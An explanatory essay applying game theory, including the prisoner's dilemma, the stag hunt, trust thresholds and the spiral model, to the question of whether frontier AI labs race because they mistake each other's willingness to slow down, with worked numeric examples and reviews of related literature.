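# Do AI Labs Mistake an Assurance Game for a Prisoner's Dilemma?

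## The two games and the mistake between them

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They compete hard, but some of their leaders say the technology is moving too fast. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic study that starts from Amodei's proposal. The usual objection is that no lab can do this alone, because a lab that slows its research may lose its commercial lead to a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that people in the industry raise this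 objection too.

That objection depends on a forecast of what the rivals would do. The forecast may be correct, or it may be a kind of error that scholars of war and arms races have studied since the 1950s, in which two sides would each hold back if they could count on the other to do the same, but both press ahead because they can't. Game theorists model these possibilities as two simple games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would rather hold back together than race together. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side wants to race only if the other races. The hypothesis is that frontier labs are in an assurance game, mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma, and race as a result.

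### Four outcomes, two rankings

Suppose two labs can each either restrain, which means slowing down for safety, or race, which means developing as fast as possible. Their choices give four possible outcomes, and game theorists use a letter for each outcome's value to the lab whose choice they are studying.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab restrains** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
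| **Lab races** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Each lab does better by racing, whether its rival shows restraint (T > R) or races (P > S). So both labs race and get P, although both would have preferred R.

An assurance game has the order R > T ≥ P > S, which differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the top two outcomes have changed places. A lab's best response to a rival that races is still to race, but if the rival shows restraint, the lab now does better to show restraint too.

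The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, whose hunters must work together to bring down a stag, though any one of them can catch a hare alone. The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, ranked the hunter's outcomes from best to worst: sharing the stag, chasing a rabbit while the others stay at their posts, everyone chasing rabbits, and staying at one's post while someone else runs off. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe two types of player whose top two payoffs are swapped. The "benign" player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, while the "hostile" player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Either type gets 0 if both sides defect and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

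The swap changes which outcomes are stable. An equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone. A prisoner's dilemma played once has only one equilibrium, in which both players race. An assurance game has two, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race between states to build superintelligent AI, calls the assurance game a "trust dilemma" because cooperation is stable if the players can reach it.

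The best outcome is easy to overlook, and when R is missing from the table, an assurance game looks just like a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, considered what would follow if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case in which neither built, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

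### How much trust restraint takes

A lab in an assurance game has to guess what its rival will do. Let p be the probability it puts on the rival restraining. Restraint then brings R with probability p and S otherwise, while racing brings T with probability p and P otherwise. Restraint is at least as good when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what the lab gains by restraining if the rival restrains too, and on the right is what it loses if the rival races, each weighted by its probability. Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of a rival's restraint at which restraining is the better choice:

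p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

If R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds. A lab that thinks its rival is 60% likely to restrain expects 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from restraining and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 from racing. It therefore races, even though it likes mutual restraint best and thinks the rival will probably restrain. If the rival reasons the same way, each lab gets 2 when both could have had 4.

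In a prisoner's dilemma R − T is negative, so the left side of the inequality is always smaller than the right, and no amount of trust makes restraint worthwhile in a single round. In an assurance game the threshold depends on the payoffs. If being left behind is a catastrophe, say S = −4, the threshold rises from 67% to about 86%. Jervis makes the same point with a starving hunter, who is likely to go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. If racing alone is worth no more than racing together, so that T falls to 2, the threshold drops to 50%.

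In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) express the same threshold as a maximum chance of facing a hostile player. Players are either normal types, who have assurance payoffs, or bad types, who always take the hostile action. Among AI developers, a bad type would be a committed racer, one that would race even if it were certain that all the others would show restraint. Peace is possible only if neither side puts the chance of facing a bad type above 1 − p*, which is one in three with the numbers above.

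One-sided trust does not help. Suppose everyone knows that lab A is normal, but A strongly suspects that lab B is not. A will race out of fear. B expects this and races too, even though it never doubted A's character.

The order of moves matters too. If A goes first and B can see what it did, A can no longer hope to race while B restrains, so T drops out of its calculation. Restraint brings A 4 if B is normal and 0 if B is bad, while racing brings 2 for sure. A therefore does better by restraining if the chance that B is normal is above one half, and a lab that puts this chance at 60% would slow down. But this depends on B reading the move correctly, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky let B sometimes mistake restraint for racing. If B races whenever it thinks A has raced, then at 60% an error rate above one in six makes racing the better choice for A again.

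### The security dilemma and two kinds of error

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and give it a reason to respond. Both sides can end up arming against each other even though neither wanted a conflict.

The political scientist John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when there is no authority above competing groups, each gathers power to escape the power of the others, which alarms the others and makes them prepare for the worst. The historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at a very similar idea at about the same time, but put more stress on psychology. According to *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008), Butterfield held that people cannot understand how their own peaceful intentions could look threatening to someone else. He saw no prospect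 of statesmen overcoming this, whereas Herz thought that adversaries could come to understand each other's fear. *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008) is about this disagreement.

A lab makes a first-order error when it misjudges what a rival wants, for instance when it mistakes a lab that would gladly restrain for a committed racer. The psychologist Scott Plous used the term "perceptual dilemma" for cases where both sides most prefer mutual restraint but each thinks the other most prefers a one-sided advantage. A lab makes a second-order error when it misjudges what a rival expects. For example, A might know that B has assurance payoffs, with a threshold of two thirds, but think that B puts the chance of A's restraint at only one half. A would then expect B to race, and so race too. If B's estimate was actually 80%, A misjudged B's expectations despite knowing its payoffs.

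One error can also lead to the other. A lab that is sure of its own good intentions may assume everyone can see them, and then attribute a rival's acceleration to greed when the rival was acting out of fear.

Small doubts about the other side's beliefs can prevent cooperation. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) model two countries that are slightly unsure whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Each gets its own slightly noisy reading of the situation. A country with a bad enough reading is certain that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and defects. A country with a slightly better reading thinks there is about an even chance that the other's reading was worse than its own, in which case the other will defect. If its trust threshold is above one half, it defects too. The same reasoning then applies to a country with a slightly better reading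 still, and so on for every better reading. In the only equilibrium, both countries always defect, even when each is certain that they are in a stag hunt and certain that the other is certain of it.

Probably no chief executive reasons through such a chain, and Acharya and Ramsay offer it only as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them. The more modest practical lesson is that knowing a rival's preferences may not be enough.

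### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis about the labs contains three separate claims:

1. The labs prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. In the notation above, R > T.
2. They wrongly believe that their rivals would race regardless, and this puts their estimate of the rivals' restraint below the trust threshold.
3. If they learned what their rivals really want and expect, they would restrain.

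Labs may be wrong to believe that their rivals would go on racing even if those rivals were sure that everyone else would slow down. The hypothesis that they are wrong about this is compatible with labs predicting one another's actual behaviour well. When every lab is racing, a lab that expects its rivals to race is right, because each lab's fear leads it to race and so makes the other labs' fears come true.

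The claim about correction can fail even when the other two hold. Suppose a lab will hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If the lab puts that chance at 40% and then learns that the right figure is 60%, it has corrected an overly pessimistic belief but will still not hold back.

### Other explanations of the same race

Labs could be racing without having mistaken the game they are in. They may be in a true prisoner's dilemma, where the prize for winning is worth the added danger to them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives this some support. In its model, when one lab adopts the slower pace that would suit all the labs together, its rivals slow only part of the way, and their response depends on how the prizes are arranged. The lab that slowed first therefore loses ground for a modest gain in safety, even if no lab holds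 a false belief.

Or the labs may be right that a rival is committed to racing. Booth and Wheeler would call this a strategic challenge rather than a security dilemma, as they do when a government rightly concludes that another state is a definite threat. One such lab might be enough to make restraint fail for the rest, as one deserter loses the stag for the whole party. Restraint by every rival also becomes less likely as the number of rivals grows. If a lab has three rivals and gives each an independent 85% chance of restraining, the chance that all three do is about 61%, which is below the threshold of two thirds.

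The remaining possibility is that the labs know each other's preferences but aren't confident that anyone will act on them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when both sides move at once, mutual racing remains an equilibrium no matter how little they suspect each other. Jervis lists ordinary reasons for such doubts. The other hunter might misunderstand the situation, give in to an impulse, or worry about a third member of the party, and leaders can't bind their successors.

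All these stories predict the same racing. They come apart over what labs would do if their information or their rivals' conduct changed.

| Explanation | Does the lab prefer mutual restraint to racing alone? | What does it believe about its rivals? | What would point to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Yes | They would race regardless (wrong) | The rivals privately rank mutual restraint first, and the lab slows once it learns this |
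| True prisoner's dilemma | No | Makes no difference | The lab keeps racing after it has verified that every rival has slowed |
| Committed racer | Yes | At least one would race regardless (right) | That rival keeps racing after all the others have verifiably slowed |
| No confidence in action | Yes | They prefer mutual restraint but may race anyway (right) | Learning the rivals' preferences changes nothing; watching them slow does |

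A lab's public statement that it would slow down if the others did is weak evidence that it would, because a committed racer could say the same. Better evidence would be a costly signal, an act that is worthwhile for a lab willing to show restraint but not for a committed racer. Yoder and Haynes use a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which two players meet twice and the first meeting can matter more or less than the second. If very little is at stake in the first meeting, even hostile players cooperate, to gain trust they can exploit in the second. If too much is at stake, even benign players are afraid to cooperate. When the stakes are in between, only benign players cooperate, so cooperation shows that a player is benign.

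Even real restraint doesn't prove that a lab has assurance payoffs. Jervis notes that if players expect to repeat a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, racing is no longer the only rational choice, and each may be willing to give up the power to defect if the others do the same. A lab with prisoner's dilemma payoffs could therefore slow down alongside its rivals for fear of what they would do otherwise. To distinguish it from a lab with assurance payoffs, it would help to know whether it speeds up when no one would notice.

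*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* makes a more basic complaint, that both games are usually inadequate models of the conflicts scholars have used them to explain. The complaint has some force for AI labs, which choose how fast to go as well as whether to race, and which choose again every month. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this kind of choice. Its two firms can pick any speed at every moment, from a complete pause to flat out, and a shared interest in avoiding a bad outcome can still lead them to hold back. The two games remain distinct in such a setting, but it is harder to tell which one a rival is playing, because a rival that responds to a slowdown by easing off a little might have either set of preferences.

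## Whether an AI race has the payoffs of an assurance game

A lab can mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma only if it prefers mutual restraint to racing while others hold back (R > T). Whether it does depends a good deal on how dangerous it thinks winning would be.

### How dangerous winning has to be

Suppose two labs each decide whether to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If neither builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. If one builds it, there is a chance q that its AI causes a catastrophe, which costs both labs D. Otherwise the AI does what its builder wants, so the builder gains W and the other lab loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI matters. The four expected payoffs are

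R = 0

T = (1 − q)W − qD

P = −qD

S = −(1 − q)W − qD.

There is no W in P because a lab in an even race is as likely to gain W as to lose it. Mutual restraint beats racing alone when qD > (1 − q)W, or

q > W / (W + D).

When q is between 0 and 1, R is better than P and P is better than S. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and an assurance game above it. If catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so a lab leader who takes such a figure seriously and thinks catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer that nobody race.

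In this model, how bad it would be for the other side to win, which people who argue for racing often stress, has no effect on which game the labs are in. A worse defeat lowers S and P but leaves R and T unchanged. It does, however, raise the amount of trust a lab needs before it will restrain. With the payoffs above, if losing is as bad as winning is good, the trust threshold is (1 − q)W / qD. When D is nine times W, a lab that puts q at 20% will then restrain if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the same lab must think this at least 62% likely. A lab that puts q at 12%, only just inside the assurance game, needs 81% even when losing is no worse than winning is good.

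### What happens when the assumptions change

A losing lab's AI might also be dangerous. Suppose it is as likely to be misaligned as the winner's and, if misaligned, has an even chance of causing a catastrophe. A lab then adds to the danger by racing against a rival that is also racing. With D still nine times W, a lab that puts q above about 22% does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. If such a lab races anyway, a mistaken belief about its rival can't be the reason, because its best move doesn't depend on what the rival does.

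Labs also don't usually have equal chances of winning. If q is below about 6%, a lab with an 80% chance would rather both labs raced than both held back, so it would not want a mutual pause. The 10% threshold doesn't change, because a lab that races alone is certain to win whatever its chances against a rival. But the favourite loses more than the underdog if it holds back and its rival races. At a q of 20%, the favourite needs to be 56% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, while the underdog needs to be only 24% sure.

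The assumption that a pause is worth nothing is less safe. If a pause is worth V to each lab, the threshold becomes (W − V) / (W + D). Labs that could comfortably go on selling their existing models might value a pause at half of W, and then mutual restraint would be the better outcome at any risk above 5%. If a pause leaves them worse off by half of W, because investors leave or they still have to pay for data centres, the risk has to be above 15%.

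Some of that loss may be personal. An executive who expects superintelligent AI to cure ageing may believe that victory would add centuries to their life, while a catastrophe would take away only the few decades they have left. For someone who counts only their own life, W might therefore be larger than D. If it were nine times larger, racing alone would look better at any risk of catastrophe below 90%. Heads of government rarely reason this way, but the head of a lab might. This is a much stronger argument against never building such AI than against slowing down for three years, since the executive's only added risk from the delay is dying in the meantime.

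Pacing also changes the calculation because the labs would still build superintelligent AI, just later and at some lower risk. Suppose that after a joint slowdown they have the same even race as before. Then a lab that puts the present risk at 20% and D at nine times W prefers the slowdown to racing alone only if the slowdown brings the risk down to about 11% or less. If it expects the extra time to reduce the risk only to 15%, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. So which game a lab is in depends on both its leader's estimate of the present risk and how much of that risk more time would remove. People who agree about the present risk can still disagree about how much more time would reduce it.

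### When labs disagree about the risk

Labs need not agree about q. Suppose both think a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, but a cautious lab puts the risk at 20% and a confident lab puts it at 5%. In units of W, their payoffs are:

| Outcome for the lab | Cautious lab (q = 20%) | Confident lab (q = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone (T) | −1.0 | +0.5 |
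| Both race (P) | −1.8 | −0.45 |
| It restrains alone (S) | −2.6 | −1.4 |
| Ranking | R > T > P > S | T > R > P > S |

The cautious lab has assurance payoffs, while the confident lab has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and will therefore race whatever the other lab does. The confident lab wants to avoid a catastrophe as much as the cautious lab does, but thinks one is less likely. The cautious lab is then right to distrust it and to race as well, since racing gives the cautious lab −1.8 and holding back gives it −2.6.

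This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, because from outside, the cautious lab looks just like a lab with a mistaken belief. It sincerely says it would stop if the others did. But reassuring the confident lab about the cautious lab's intentions would achieve nothing, while evidence about the danger might work. If the two labs shared their evidence and both settled on 12.5%, halfway between their estimates, both would have assurance payoffs, though each would have to be about 78% sure that the other would hold back before it did so itself.

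Labs may also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. Suppose each lab thinks itself the more careful developer, and so puts the risk at 5% if it wins and 20% if its rival wins. Each lab then expects a payoff of +0.5 from racing alone, the same as the confident lab in the table, and −1.05 from mutual racing. Both labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither has misjudged what the other wants, but at least one is wrong to think itself more careful. More trust in the rival's willingness to pause would not help here either.

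In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe how cooperation among AI companies can break down when they estimate the risks differently. A less cautious company sees little harm in not cooperating when a rival does. More cautious companies notice this and expect less cooperation from it, and they also expect more harm if it gets ahead. Both expectations give them less reason to hold back themselves.

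### Models of a race between states

Much of the formal work on this question is about the United States and China. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The country that builds it receives A and the other receives a smaller benefit B. Each has an even chance of building it if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

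A country that accelerates while the other doesn't raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. Despite the report's title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when that gain is larger than c. Otherwise it has the assurance ranking. Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 25%, so accelerating alone adds 20 to the expected prize. If c is 15, accelerating alone yields 65 and mutual restraint yields 60, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 25, accelerating alone yields only 55, which is less than mutual restraint, but a country still has to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

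Since both countries incur c as soon as one of them accelerates, a country facing a racing rival no longer has a safety reason to go slowly. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one, which would change the game. They also assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, so their model cannot represent the case of the cautious and the confident lab. They list differing perceptions as a topic for further study.

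A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic about cooperation. It starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Adding destabilising new weapons, repeated play or the option of a pre-emptive strike strengthens the incentives to compete. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. This fits the simpler models, in which players prefer mutual restraint only when the danger is large relative to the prize.

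Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the danger is large enough and the prize smaller than it looks. They accept the prisoner's dilemma as the racers' own picture of the situation, then change its payoffs in three steps:

| Step in the argument | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race makes catastrophe more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
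| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They warn readers to look only at the order of the numbers. Their longest argument is about risk. They list five kinds of catastrophe, including AI takeover, misuse and a preventive war, and point out that solving the technical problem of making AI do what its developers intend would remove only one of them. They add that racing wastes safety research, because a test that finds a model dangerous is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. But in the table all this lowers only the value of mutual racing. The order stays the same, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

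The step about dominance lowers the payoff from racing alone (T) to that of mutual restraint (R), on the grounds that a leader may need to be far ahead before it can overpower anyone, and that rivals can copy its methods, steal its models or sabotage its data centres before then. A country that is certain its rival will hold back would gain nothing by racing. But any doubt tips it towards racing, because holding back alone is worse than racing together.

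The payoffs become those of an assurance game only at the last step, which is also the step most open to challenge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise R because countries that cooperate could also share safety research, prepare their societies and verify each other's promises. Two countries that don't yet have such arrangements, or don't expect them to work, have no reason to value mutual restraint at 5. But the table probably understates the effect of risk. A country racing alone can also cause a catastrophe, so the dangers ought to lower T as well as P, as they do in the model with W and D. The payoffs would then be those of an assurance game even without the last step.

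They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that will race no matter what. They think this case is unrealistic, because no country is bound to race, and a country that holds back makes its rivals less likely to race. They wrote in 2025 that no AGI race was under way, citing modest government investment, the movement of talent between labs and countries, and the many models that anyone could download. Even if governments were not racing, this evidence offers little reassurance about companies, which were already competing for the same customers.

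### What a firm stands to win and lose

The calculation of danger, prize and odds applies to companies as well as countries. But companies can't launch pre-emptive strikes, or make and enforce treaties as governments can. Doubts about whether a lead would last still apply, at least in part. If a rival can catch up by training on a leading model's answers, a lab gains less by winning and gives up less by pausing. Companies also have concerns that hardly feature in a contest for military dominance, such as this year's revenue, market share and whether they will exist in five years.

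Revenue can turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a race of many rounds, with some return on investment in each round before AGI arrives. In the example above, mutual restraint was worth 60 and racing alone 55. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, nine rounds will pass without it on average. If racing alone earns 0.6 more than restraint in each of those rounds, the extra revenue averages 5.4, which exceeds the gap of 5 and makes racing alone the better choice. A lab could therefore prefer a shared slowdown on the AGI payoffs alone and still be tempted to race by the customers it would win before AGI arrives.

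This calculation assumes that each side picks a pace and sticks to it. If each can retaliate, restraint can last despite a bigger temptation to race, as in any repeated prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if both sides do better in the meantime by restraining themselves than by racing.

A lab also can't lose more than everything it owns, so, as Askell and colleagues note, companies may give too little weight to catastrophes that cost more than they could ever pay. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion would gain another $4 trillion by winning. If it counts only its own money, a catastrophe is a quarter as bad as winning is good, and racing alone is the better outcome at any risk below 80%. For the threshold to be 10%, the people who run the lab have to count other people's losses, or at least their own deaths. The hypothesis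 perhaps depends most on whether they do. A purely profit-seeking lab would very likely be in a prisoner's dilemma, while a lab run by people who take their own warnings seriously could well be in an assurance game.

Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit so that they can study a worst case. They don't believe the assumption is true, and they warn that treating companies as if they were purely profit-driven can become self-fulfilling.

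*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers, which can be businesses or nations. Developers either follow safety procedures or skip them to go faster, at the risk of a setback that wipes out their earnings. They copy whichever strategy has been doing well, rather than reasoning about each other. If skipping safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast and the prize is close, developers would all be better off following the procedures once the risk of a setback is above 33%, but they settle on doing so only when the risk is above 78%.

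Ignoring the small earnings along the way, this example has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between 33% and 67%, and of an assurance game when it is higher. Players in the assurance game still end up cutting corners when the risk is between 67% and 78%, because the trust threshold there is above one half. Han and colleagues also find that more developers widen the range in which safety would be better for everyone but loses out, since one corner-cutter is enough to win. When the prize is far off, earnings along the way matter more, and safe developers do better unless the risk of a setback and the chance of getting caught are both low.

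### Conditions that favour cooperation among companies

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, set out five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate. The company is confident that the others will cooperate, expects a lot from mutual cooperation (a high R), loses little if the others don't reciprocate (a high S), gains little by exploiting their cooperation (a low T), and expects mutual defection to go badly (a low P). Liability law and regulation help mainly by lowering T and P, while customers who pay more for safer products raise R and S. Cooperation is less likely when two labs are nearly tied, because a small increase in speed can win the race and each lab knows that the other is tempted to defect.

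Being first may not be worth so much. Askell and colleagues cite research on other industries suggesting that late entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. They say their own analysis covers the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

They count a company as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, which is a milder demand than a pause because the company can go on competing in everything else. This matters for the hypothesis because a lab might have assurance payoffs for one kind of restraint and prisoner's dilemma payoffs for another. Two more weeks of safety tests before a release may set a lab back so little that it would gladly run them if its rivals did the same. Halting its largest training run for a year might set it back so much that it would rather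 carry on while the others stopped.

The paper's definition of a collective action problem also covers both games. Askell and colleagues require only that each party think it will do better by defecting, given what it expects the others to do. An older definition requires that each party do better by defecting whatever the others do, which is true only in a prisoner's dilemma. Under the paper's definition, mistaken beliefs alone can sometimes cause the problem, and correcting them can then solve it. One misconception Askell and colleagues would like to see corrected is that companies' interests conflict more than they do. But they also observe that any change to payoffs or beliefs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt too, while the reverse isn't true. Someone unsure which game the labs are in would therefore do better to make racing less profitable instead of relying on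 reassurance alone.

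## How secrecy, worst-case planning and race talk keep distrust alive

A lab that wrongly believes its rival is committed to racing will race, which gives the rival a reason to race too. If the rival answered restraint with restraint, that would disprove the belief, but the lab is racing, so the rival has no restraint to answer.

### Spirals and deterrence

Jervis called this process the spiral model in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes it as how states "seeking only security can fuel competition and strain political relations". The opposite account is the deterrence model, in which conflict breaks out because nobody stood up to an aggressor in time. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) recall in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that the two models led to opposite advice during the Cold War: the United States should be friendly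 if the danger was mistrust, so that the Soviet Union would not misunderstand its motives, but tough if the danger was Soviet aggression.

Reassurance and intimidation both backfire when a lab misjudges its rival. Trying to reassure a rival that is committed to racing weakens the lab's position and gets nothing in return. If the rival is racing out of fear, intimidation confirms that fear. Deterrence also suits labs less well than states. A state deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, but a lab that trains a bigger model doesn't punish its rivals and can at most persuade them that they can't win.

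Like Butterfield, Jervis thought that leaders often fail to see how threatening their own weapons look. A leader who assumes that the other side knows his intentions are peaceful will conclude that only an aggressor could object to his weapons. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested to Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, that the new NATO treaty gave no nation cause for fear unless it was planning an attack. Acheson agreed, and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was a sign of guilt. British officials had made the same mistake before the First World War, when they called the German fleet a purely offensive weapon but often overlooked the threat that their own navy posed to Germany's colonies and trade.

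AI labs have an argument that could easily produce this blind spot. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that supporters of rapid development say alignment research, which tries to make AI do what its developers intend, requires studying the most capable models, and that these models could eventually serve as researchers themselves. OpenAI based its alignment plan on building an automated researcher with human-level ability, and Google DeepMind has also stressed how future AI could improve human oversight. A lab that believes this argument can think of its next model as a safety measure, while its rivals see only a more capable model and can't easily tell whether safety is the lab's real motive.

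### What a lab learns from watching a rival race

Jervis put much of the blame for the spiral on leaders who don't understand the dilemma they are in. Baliga and Sjöström quote his remark that if the spiral theory is correct, this is "partly because the actors do not understand it". But Kydd showed in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that an arms build-up can rationally make the other side more afraid even if nobody is biased. A lab whose leaders had read Jervis might therefore still be caught in a spiral.

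To see how, suppose lab A is 90% sure that lab B prefers mutual restraint. It assumes that a lab with such preferences still races 20% of the time, perhaps under pressure from investors, and that a committed racer always does. So A expects B to restrain with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, which is above the trust threshold of two thirds from the earlier examples. Then A sees B race. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B prefers mutual restraint is now

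(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.18 / 0.28,

or about 64%. A's expectation that B will restrain next time falls to 0.64 × 0.8, or 51%. That is below the threshold, so A races. If B races again and A goes on reasoning in the same way, the two figures fall to 26% and 21%.

A's arithmetic is right, but A assumes that a lab with assurance payoffs races only 20% of the time. Once B distrusts A, that figure is too low. If distrustful labs always race, whatever their preferences, A learns nothing about B's preferences from seeing B race and should still be 90% sure that B prefers mutual restraint. If distrustful labs with assurance payoffs race 80% of the time, A should be 88% sure.

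If A got this right, it would still expect B to race at first, and racing would still be its best reply. But A would know that B is probably frightened and might respond to reassurance. With the wrong assumption, A comes to think that B is probably committed to racing and that reassurance would be wasted.

The effect is stronger when a lab thinks that its rivals rarely slip. If A had assumed that labs with assurance payoffs race only 1% of the time, seeing B race once would have cut its confidence in B from 90% to 8%. Likewise, a lab that thinks its intelligence about rivals is nearly perfect will treat a false alarm as near proof.

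In later work, Kydd concluded that spirals between two sides that both want only security are probably a small proportion of the conflicts we observe, especially as information improves. This counts against the hypothesis about AI labs, because it suggests that when two parties are racing, at least one of them usually wants to win. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that Kydd's result comes from a model with a single encounter. When the two sides meet repeatedly, conflict that neither wants can remain fairly likely even when misreadings become extremely rare.

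### What secrecy hides

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of repeated encounters also shows why the kind of secrecy matters. As in their single-encounter model, the player who moves second can mistake restraint for racing, but now the players take turns going first. In one version, both players see how the second player read the move. Suppose A slows down and B mistakes this for racing. A knows about the mistake, so it understands why B then races and can try slowing down again. If both players want peace, they eventually convince each other that they do.

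In the other version, only B knows how it read A's move. A slows down, sees B race, and can't tell whether B misread the slowdown or would have raced anyway. If B did misread it and A races in reply, B will think its reading was right. A single error can start a long conflict, or a permanent one in which neither side learns anything more about the other. So a lab needs to know what its rivals think it is doing, as well as what they are doing.

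AI labs can easily misread one another. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that misperceptions are more common where actions are hard to observe, as in covert or cyber operations, and between groups with little shared history. Labs often share a good deal of history because researchers move between them, but training runs take place out of sight. Labs that judge rivals by their releases will also see more of the racing than of the restraint, because a lab usually announces a finished model but has nothing to show when it decides not to start a training run. Secrecy can also make a rival look further ahead than it is, as in the American fear of a Soviet "missile gap" in the late 1950s.

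Secrecy also removes a reason to hold back. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) is that players can reassure each other if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A two-round calculation shows how this can work. Labs with assurance payoffs have the same values as before (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0), while a committed racer has R = 3 and T = 4, with P and S unchanged. Each lab thinks the other is 60% likely to have assurance payoffs.

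In a single round both labs race, because their 60% trust is below the 67% threshold. Now suppose there is a second round, and each lab can see what the other did in the first. If labs with assurance payoffs restrain in the first round and committed racers don't, each lab knows the other's type by the second. A lab with assurance payoffs that restrains at first expects 2.4 in the first round and 3.2 in the second, for a total of 5.6. If it races at first, it expects 2.6, but its rival then takes it for a committed racer, so it gets only 2 in the second round, for a total of 4.6. Restraining at first is the better choice at any level of trust above 40%. A committed racer wouldn't pretend to be trustworthy, because it would expect 5.0 from pretending and 5.2 from racing straight away.

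This depends on the labs seeing each other's first move. If they can't, restraint in the first round builds no trust, and the threshold in each round is 67% again. Jervis recommends inspection for the same reason. He also recommends splitting one large exchange into many small ones, so that neither side can lose much at any step. He adds that even perfect inspection can't rule out a later change of mind, though it can give warning of one.

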